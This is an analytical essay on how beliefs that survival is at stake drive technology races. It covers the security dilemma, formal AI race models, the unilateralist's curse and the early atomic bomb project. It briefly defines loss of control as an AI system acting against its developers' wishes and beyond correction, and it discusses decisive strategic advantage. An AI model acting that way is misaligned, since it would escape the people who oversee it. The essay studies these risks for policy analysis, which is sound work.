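# How the belief that survival is at stake affects racing and unilateral action in technology competition

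## What it means to believe that survival is at stake

A technology race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to finish first. Governments have raced to build atomic bombs and missiles, and governments and companies now compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In several of these races, leaders believed that losing would mean the end of their country or company. In some, they also believed that the technology could destroy everyone, including the winner. Such beliefs affect how much safety leaders give up for speed and whether they act alone or with others.

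The belief that survival is at stake explains very little about what a person will do until one knows whose survival they have in mind and what they think threatens it. Two scientists who could build the same weapon might both hold this belief and do opposite things. One builds the weapon because she fears that an enemy will have it before her own country does, while the other stops work because he fears what it will do in anyone's hands.

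### Whose survival, and from what

Stakes are existential when one possible outcome would end the actor (a company, a regime or a nation) or humanity. Perceived stakes are what the actors believed at the time they stood to lose, whether or not they were right.

A threat to "survival" can mean very different losses. A company fails when it runs out of money, and its staff find other jobs. A regime ends when other people take power, though the country may carry on and even do better. A nation can end through conquest or through the killing of its people, which are themselves very different outcomes. For humanity, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, counts anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction as existential.

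Leaders do not always say which of these they mean, and the answer can change how we interpret their claims. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states for the sake of every state's peace. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that revolutions abroad could encourage groups inside Austria to overturn the existing order. Metternich was therefore partly protecting Austria's regime. Britain did not face this risk, and its leaders rejected the doctrine.

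Two fears recur in these competitions. One is defeat by a rival who gets the technology first. In the strongest form of this fear, the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate or disarm everybody else. The other is disaster from the technology itself, such as an escaped germ or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts war as a third, separate danger. War is hard to classify because it may be how a competitor is defeated, and it may also result from everyone's efforts to avoid defeat.

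The two fears usually push in opposite directions because more precaution lowers both the chance of an accident and the chance of finishing first (the safety-speed trade-off). Suppose a government thinks that rushing would cut its chance of defeat by 20 percentage points and raise the chance of a disaster by 5. Rushing then looks sensible unless the government considers the disaster more than four times as bad as defeat. (A version of this comparison appears in the formal race models as "enmity".) An official who considers defeat as bad as the end of the world will accept any rush that reduces the risk of defeat by more than it raises the risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of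 AI.

Fear of the technology slows people down when they think their own restraint will affect whether or how it gets built, but someone who is sure it is coming anyway may decide that careful people should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for an American lead in AI partly for this reason, since a country well ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan rests on two doubtful assumptions: that China would not attack while the United States pulled away, and that Washington would then want to use its lead for safety.

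### Acting alone

Unilateral action means building, deploying, attacking or abstaining without the agreement of others who bear the consequences. Examples include a laboratory releasing an untested system, a government bombing a neighbour's reactor, and a government signing a treaty against a weapon but continuing a secret programme.

Abstaining belongs on the list because it too moves risk onto other people. A country that gives up a weapon on its own leaves its allies with less protection, and a cautious company that drops out may leave the field to reckless ones. Unilateral restraint can also be partial. In Jervis's example from the nuclear standoff of the 1970s, a state with no wish to attack could decline to develop the means of hunting the other side's missile submarines. But he adds that the state may want the same research to learn how the enemy could find its own submarines.

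When several actors are each able to go ahead, one side's restraint does not stop the others. The least cautious of them may then decide for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

### The security dilemma

Countries that want only to keep what they have can still end up arming against each other. Jervis explains this with the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to keep its sea lanes open. A navy that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so Germans had reason for alarm whatever the British intended.

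Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter will still go for the rabbit if he doubts the others. Jervis thinks the most important factor is how much a hunter loses if he holds his position while somebody else runs. If missing a meal means starvation, he is likely to defect even if he prefers the stag and trusts his companions.

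Suppose, to illustrate the strength of this effect, that a share of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit caught while the others stay put is worth 3, a rabbit when everyone is chasing rabbits is worth 2, and going hungry is worth 0. With a single companion, waiting for the stag is the better choice if the chance that he will wait too is more than two in three. If going hungry is fatal and therefore worth minus 100, the required chance rises to about 99 in 100. The hunters are no greedier or less friendly than before, but believing that a single letdown would kill them makes almost any doubt about the other man a sufficient reason to defect. Jervis interprets the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb in the same way, with opponents thinking that the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead and advocates thinking that it had none.

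Jervis notes that the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma turns into Chicken, the game of two drivers heading for a collision, if mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides. Each side then does better to give way if it expects the other to hold firm, and each tries to look like the one that will hold firm. Fear that a technology could cause a shared disaster should have this effect on a race. But Chicken understates the danger of giving way, because a driver who swerves survives, while a country that drops out of a race for something that could kill everyone is still exposed to whatever the other side builds.

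How severe the dilemma is depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell attacking forces from defending ones. Fortresses are clearly defensive, for example, but tanks can be used either to repel an invasion or to lead one. Jervis combines the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

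| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but both sides may find levels of arms that leave each fairly safe. |
| **Attacking and defending forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

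Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the conditions themselves. Before 1914, most leaders thought that attackers had a large advantage and that the next war would be short and do the winner little harm. The war soon showed that they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argues that Europe behaved much like the doubly dangerous world, though it could have been the doubly stable one if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. He admits that the theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war.

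Nuclear weapons fit the scheme oddly. No defence against them works, yet a state that can still retaliate after a first strike is about as safe as if defence had the advantage, since attacking it would be suicidal. The second condition looks unfavourable in the case of AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

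Two kinds of attack follow from these fears. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker believes that the future balance of power will be intolerable and that no promise from the rival would hold. A pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival's missiles or armies are about to strike. Bismarck once described preventive war as suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy pick the moment.

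### How the belief changes what people do

The frightened hunter in the stag hunt reasons correctly from what he believes. Psychologists offer a further mechanism, in which people accept more risk to avoid a sure loss than to pursue a gain. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave students and university staff hypothetical choices about money. Offered a certain gain of 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, 80 per cent took the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble, although its average loss was larger. People judge outcomes against a reference point, usually their current position, so a leader who regards today's lead as normal and expects to lose it is in the same position as the participants when they faced a loss.

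But in the same paper, 83 per cent of respondents preferred losing 5 for certain to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, the kind of preference that leads people to buy insurance. A government in a dangerous race faces both a likely defeat and an unlikely catastrophe, so prospect theory does not by itself predict that it will race. The theory does suggest that the choice depends heavily on which loss people already treat as settled. The paper's questions also involved small hypothetical sums, so the results may not carry over to a cabinet deciding about war.

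Political scientists have studied what the claim of danger allows a leader to do. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker declares that something of value faces a threat to its existence, and if the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can break rules that would otherwise bind. The theory applies equally to real and imaginary dangers because it is about the claim and its acceptance. The legal scholar Craig Martin reports in *Climate Change and Global Security* that critics of the practice associate it with wider executive power, secrecy, suspended rights and a weaker rule of law. In a technology race, the rules a leader sets aside may well include those that keep the technology safe, such as requirements for outside review and open debate about the risks.

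Threat inflation is the exaggeration of a danger by people who profit from alarm. It is easiest for a group that has a stake in competitive policies and knows more than the people it is trying to persuade. Rendall and colleagues suspect something like this in talk of an AI race between the United States and China. They trace much of that talk to lobbying by the technology industry, though they grant that some of the people spreading the story probably believe it. Even an unfounded fear can affect policy. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts how that fear fed a build-up. A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate can still be true, so to judge whether a threat was inflated, it is better to compare what the alarmed party said in public with what its own information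 showed.

Sears asked why governments so seldom declare an emergency on behalf of humanity. His doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing stories about security, one about protecting the nation from other states and one about protecting humankind from the technology. Sears argues that when the national story prevails among the great powers, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger, and cooperation fails. Which story prevails depends on the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and goals of the domestic groups promoting each story, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threats. He tested the argument on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, on the treaty banning biological weapons, and on AI since 2014.

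Three cases cannot establish a general law, and at least one of them has a rival explanation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also study the atomic talks of the 1940s, along with the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, treating them as lasting conditions that don't demand extraordinary action now. In a period of calm between the great powers, Sears would expect cooperation to become easier, but on Uchaev and Kvartalnov's account leaders might keep putting it off.

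The choice between nation and humanity is an odd one, since no nation outlives humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues in the case of nuclear weapons that failing to protect humanity also defeats the basic aim of national security, which is survival. So the conflict Sears describes comes less from states' interests than from which danger their leaders see as closer and more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that writing about AI as a national contest helps bring about the dangerous world it describes.

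Declaring an emergency for humanity would also carry some danger. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Leaders who claim to be saving everyone may ask for exemptions at least as large as those sought by leaders who claim to be saving their country.

### Four questions for each case

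Cases as different as a wartime bomb project and a commercial AI laboratory are easier to compare if we ask what the actors in each believed was at stake, and for whom. Jervis separates two parts of this question: how likely the actors thought it was that the other side would harm them, and how much they were willing to give up for a little more safety. France and Britain differed on both in their views of Germany in the 1920s and 1930s.

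The belief that a rival is racing can be false at first and become true later, because the belief itself can start a race. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously racing towards AI far beyond human ability, and that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it is. Suspicion of a rival can also be correct. In the 1930s, British leaders were anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 1914 and wrongly treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

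To show that the belief led actors to give up safety or cooperation, a researcher needs specific examples, such as a skipped test or a refused inspection, and some reason to think the actors would have acted otherwise without the belief.

People in a race often overlook some of their options. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and he concluded that Britain should build. Jervis, who reprints the passage in a footnote, remarks that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

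## Models of cutting corners and of acting alone

Researchers have modeled the trade-off between safety and speed as formal games in which each competitor chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others face the same choice. The games are much simpler than any real race, but their designers must state exactly how bad defeat is compared with disaster, which politicians seldom do.

### The basic race

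*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

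A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum μ depends on the technology. If μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by cutting corners.

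If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Now let one team trim its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Whenever this turns a defeat into a victory, the team gains the difference between its own success and a rival's, which is s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

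se/μ = 1/n, so **s = μ/(en)**

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If their enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. With five teams, the same fall in enmity lowers the risk only from 80 to 60 per cent, so reducing enmity helps less when more teams are racing.

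Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level is the gap between them divided by e, again with a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
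|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes all four races more dangerous. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the other conditions. Private knowledge is worse at half enmity in the table. But if ability matters more (μ = 2), two teams at full enmity face a risk of 33 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public. A weak team can win only if every other team is weak too, which becomes unlikely as μ grows, whereas a close finish needs only one rival near the top.

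Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's victory. People who say "better dead than Red" hold this preference. Extending the no-information formula to e = 2 gives two teams a 75 per cent risk of disaster. A team with enmity above 1 would also have a reason to keep its safety research secret, since it would rather see the rival's system fail than succeed.

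### Luck and secrecy

In this model the best score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but state 1 now wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where exp is the exponential function. This is a logistic contest function, and the number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 5 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

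States have little reason to cut corners when luck largely determines who wins, so more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are generally more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', and for states that know only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than an extremely uncertain one. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m passes 20.

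Luck also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. When two states reveal their capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are level and abandon precautions to get ahead. The second effect is stronger when luck matters little. As luck becomes more important, a small cut in safety gives a level competitor much less of an advantage, and both states quickly become more careful. States that keep their capabilities secret adjust more slowly. Much of their risk comes from weak competitors, which cut corners to catch up without knowing whether their rival is strong or weak.

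In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. So the earlier warning about information applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. Complete ignorance, even of one's own capability, is at least as safe as private knowledge at any level of decisiveness, but a government can hardly choose to be that ignorant.

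Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, and they think it rose this way during the Manhattan Project. States act on their beliefs about m, so a government that wrongly thinks success is close and predictable may sacrifice safety for very little gain.

They illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly showed that it was slightly ahead by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit about four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and started no race, because its rivals did not know that they were behind. These examples show how the model might apply but don't test it. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had little capacity to race in any case.

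In the model, enmity (e) can arise because two states are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be very harmful. Even bitter rivals will not risk much for a slightly better fighter jet. A belief that the technology will decide who survives can therefore raise e between states that had no serious quarrel before.

If one state cares less about a disaster than the other and cuts corners, the more careful state responds by cutting corners too. If the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing its own version of the technology, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

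### The dangerous laggard

These two models reduce a race to a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two states that learn over time. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and defeat lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

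Most of the factors in this model can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the other factors, but greater enmity always raises the risk where it has any effect.

The most dangerous competitor is a laggard that still has a decent chance of winning with the technology it already has. A laggard with no real chance is better off waiting. A capable laggard that sees defeat as very bad will risk using technology it barely understands, and the leader may then take more risks as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy something just as powerful that it understands better, so the danger falls. When defeat seems only moderately bad or the laggard's technology is poor, the danger instead rises as the laggard catches up.

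In Armstrong and colleagues' public-knowledge race, by contrast, the danger is always greatest when teams are level. Teams in this model cannot learn or wait, so a team that draws level has no safer way to compete.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a safer technology can lead to more disasters, through what they call risk compensation. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each use of a state's most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster, both states deploy that version at every stage. Above 17 per cent, the laggard can hold back until it catches up, and above about 20 per cent the leader can wait as well. Reducing the risk per use from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster.

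This problem arises only if the states were already cautious. If they are hostile enough to deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, making those versions safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that in some cases it would be better to wait until the safety work makes a large difference, or to improve the safety of a less powerful version that states might use as a substitute. They do not conclude that researchers should generally withhold safety work.

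They always analyse the safest stable pattern of play in their model, which real governments may fail to find. They also consider whether outsiders should help a dangerous laggard catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could work in the model, but they think reducing the enmity may be better.

### Two games that look like a race

Whether rivals can agree to stop depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares several games with deliberately simple payoffs. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a player who builds them when the other does not takes everything the other has, worth 10. The table lists your payoff first.

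| Arms race | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pass** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **You build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player passes, you get 9 by building and 0 by passing. If the other player builds, you lose 1 by building and 10 by passing. You do better by building either way, and so does the other player, even though you would both be better off if neither of you built. A promise to pass would not help by itself, because each of you would gain by breaking it.

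Grace then supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything.

| Race with a 50% chance of disaster | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If you build alone, you lose 1 and then have equal chances of gaining 10 and losing another 10, for an average of −1. If you pass while the other player builds, you lose 10 whether he conquers you or destroys you both. If you both build, you each lose 1 and have a 50 per cent chance of losing another 10.

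This is a trust game, with the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to pass or to build. An agreement to pass can now hold without punishment, provided that each side believes the other will keep it. But with these payoffs, passing is the better choice only for a player who is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will pass.

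If the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If it is above 90 per cent, each player does better by passing, whatever the other does. These thresholds fall if the loss from disaster is set at 100 instead of 10, because losing everyone is much worse than losing a war. The prisoner's dilemma then ends when the chance of disaster reaches about 8 per cent, so even a fairly small risk is enough to make an agreement stable.

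The 90 per cent line does not change however bad the disaster becomes. In this game a second builder does not increase the chance of disaster, so if the other player is certain to build, that chance is the same whether or not you build too.

### When pausing serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study whether states might stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically important work. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe gives both states −C, where C can be any size. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance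 of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none.

They find four possible outcomes:

- **Both pause** ("Safe Harmony"). Catastrophe is so costly that neither state wants to race.
- **Both race** ("Preemption"). Each state fears the other's victory more than it fears the catastrophe.
- **A trust problem** ("Trust"). The two states face a trust game like Grace's.
- **Only the leader pauses** ("Subversion"). The leader expects to win anyway and avoids the risk, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

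When two evenly matched states face the maximum winner's advantage (W = 1) and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the preprint charts, its formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they have a trust problem, and above 8.9 both pause. If W falls to 0.7, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier.

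If one state has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, then at any C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard will race. As in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard with some chance of winning is harder to restrain than the leader.

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 per cent risk, basing it partly on a survey in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. But those researchers were judging AI in general, not the danger a state adds by racing when it could have paused. In the model, the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If the risk were 5 per cent, a mutual pause between evenly matched states could hold only if C were above about 2.9.

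In these formulas, a state's choice depends on how bad catastrophe is relative to defeat, so higher stakes do not necessarily make it more careful. Compared with winning, defeat is a loss of W and catastrophe a loss of 1 + C, and all the boundaries depend on the second loss divided by the first. A leader who comes to think that both defeat and catastrophe are ten times worse than he had believed will make the same choice as before. If he comes to see defeat as the death of his nation and his view of catastrophe stays the same, he moves towards racing.

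Enmity in the earlier models is the inverse of this ratio. An e of 0.1 describes a team that considers disaster ten times as bad as defeat, so Armstrong and colleagues could already describe actors who fear disaster much more than defeat. Roussel and colleagues make a larger change by having states choose between racing and pausing, whereas teams in the earlier models could adjust their safety by tiny amounts.

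Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that began to appear in 2023. They say this conclusion requires the other variables to stay the same, which is a strong assumption. If governments have become more afraid of losing to each other over the same period, the ratio may not have changed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

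### Being in a race and merely racing

People who say that AI is an arms race may mean only that companies and governments are going fast. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes this from a situation where going fast is the best selfish choice. She imagines chess champions playing hard in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. Although they are playing chess, they are not in a chess tournament, and any who want a prize are making a mistake. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers.

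This distinction matters when people use the race as an excuse. A company may claim it has to put the public at risk because it has to win, or a government may refuse to negotiate because it assumes nothing could persuade its rival to slow down. Grace points out that both arguments hold only if the incentives really are those of a race. Some writers go further and argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose.

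In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks that Bob, who is also in the crowd, might sprint, and that she could sprint more carefully than he would.

Her reasoning would be sound if Bob were about to run and her running did not make the ice more likely to break. In a trust game, a player who races by mistake gives the other player a good reason to race. Grace accepts that holding back may not make sense if you know your opponent is racing anyway. So showing that nobody ought to be racing is only a first step, because the players also need to believe that the others have understood it.

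Speed may be the wrong response even to a rival determined to race. In one of the spreadsheet models accompanying Grace's 2022 essay, the rival spends everything on speed. An AI built without enough safety work has a 7 per cent chance of destroying everyone, and half of the safety work you do also makes the rival's AI safer. Spending everything on safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. It is still your best choice, because making the rival's victory much safer is worth more than a chance to win dangerously yourself. Grace admits that the model is probably not very good, and the result would change if the rival ignored your research. Still, the model shows that a rival's decision to race is not enough on its own to justify racing too.

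### Acting alone with good intentions

Rivalry is not the only reason that a harmful act can happen too often. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take some step that affects the rest, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will take it if she thinks that it would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors. Suppose that the step is in fact harmful, and that each member has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N members takes it is

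**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that somebody acts. With twenty members, the chance that somebody acts is 88 per cent, even though nobody in the group is selfish or unusually reckless.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value the most. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

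The same arithmetic applies when any one member can block something good. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, one government with a mistaken objection can stop it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members of a group can share and discuss their evidence, or leave the decision to an institution or a single person. A member who has to decide alone can ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour, and demand stronger evidence before she acts. In one example, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, each member of a group of two should act only if she estimates the benefit at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

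These remedies are hard to use in a race between states that believe their survival is at stake. Governments keep their best evidence secret, and no institution exists that all of them would allow to make such a decision.

The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If five governments all rely on the same faulty report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that somebody acts may be no higher than 10 per cent. Rivalry raises the chance, because an actor who expects somebody else to go ahead has less reason to hold back. In our example, each of the five can be only about 66 per cent sure that the other four will all judge correctly, which is less than the 80 per cent confidence a player needed in Grace's trust game. The models differ, since Grace's has only two players, but the comparison suggests how a few likely errors could make everyone abandon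 restraint.

Critics question whether the curse is a problem in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, notes that the 2016 version of the original paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concedes that history does not clearly support its advice to conform. The formula helps explain this, because if a step is beneficial, having many people who can take it makes it almost certain that somebody will. This is a good reason to tolerate people who act alone in most of science and politics. It is a weaker reason where a single mistake could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record such a mistake in history.

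### What the models leave out

The race models treat a country or company as one person with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government also has to win elections every few years, and may therefore make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A laboratory's director, investors and engineers may also have different things to lose.

The models also assume that competitors know how much each side fears defeat and disaster, though in a security dilemma they often do not. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be as a topic for later work. The models treat enmity as fixed too, although years of racing could plausibly make two states more hostile.

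In most of the models, a disaster harms everyone equally. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held when only the state that caused the disaster suffered, and also when there were more than two competitors.

The assumed link between safety and speed may matter more. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount, but some safety work makes a technology more useful, and an accident can delay the project that caused it. Where this is true, a competitor who wants to win has a selfish reason to be careful, and the models overestimate the danger.

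They probably also understate it because competitors in these games cannot attack each other during the race. In reality, a state that expects to lose might bomb its rival's facilities before the rival finishes. Political scientists analyse this choice with the bargaining model of war. The modelled competitors also cannot negotiate, inspect each other's laboratories or punish a broken promise. An agreement would need the threat of punishment to hold in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game, inspections that reliably showed each side what the other was doing could be enough.

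## The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In the formal models, a competitor may misjudge its rival's strength, but the rival is always in the race. The physicists who persuaded the United States to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Germany. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full industrial effort, and the Americans did not find out for more than two years.

### The fear of a German bomb

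In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had realised in 1933 that a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by each split nucleus split more nuclei, could power a bomb. He had kept the idea secret because of its military uses, and he dreaded a war in which Germany had such a weapon.

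After Hahn's discovery, Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work secret. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller met Enrico Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish but gave way to the majority, and Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that he avoided the unilateralist's curse by doing so. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in March and April, which undid the others' restraint. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a project. The Germans might well have started one anyway, since Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week.

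Szilard then turned to the government, drafting a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), Einstein's letters to Roosevelt mentioned Carl von Weizsäcker, a physicist with close ties to the German government who would know that an atomic bomb was possible. Roosevelt was sympathetic, but the work made little progress under a badly run committee with little money.

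The decisive push came from Britain. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in exile from Germany, calculated in February 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. A French estimate the year before was at least 13 tons. Frisch and Peierls argued in a memorandum for the British government that no shelter could protect a population against such a weapon and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. They wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if Britain never intended to attack with the bomb.

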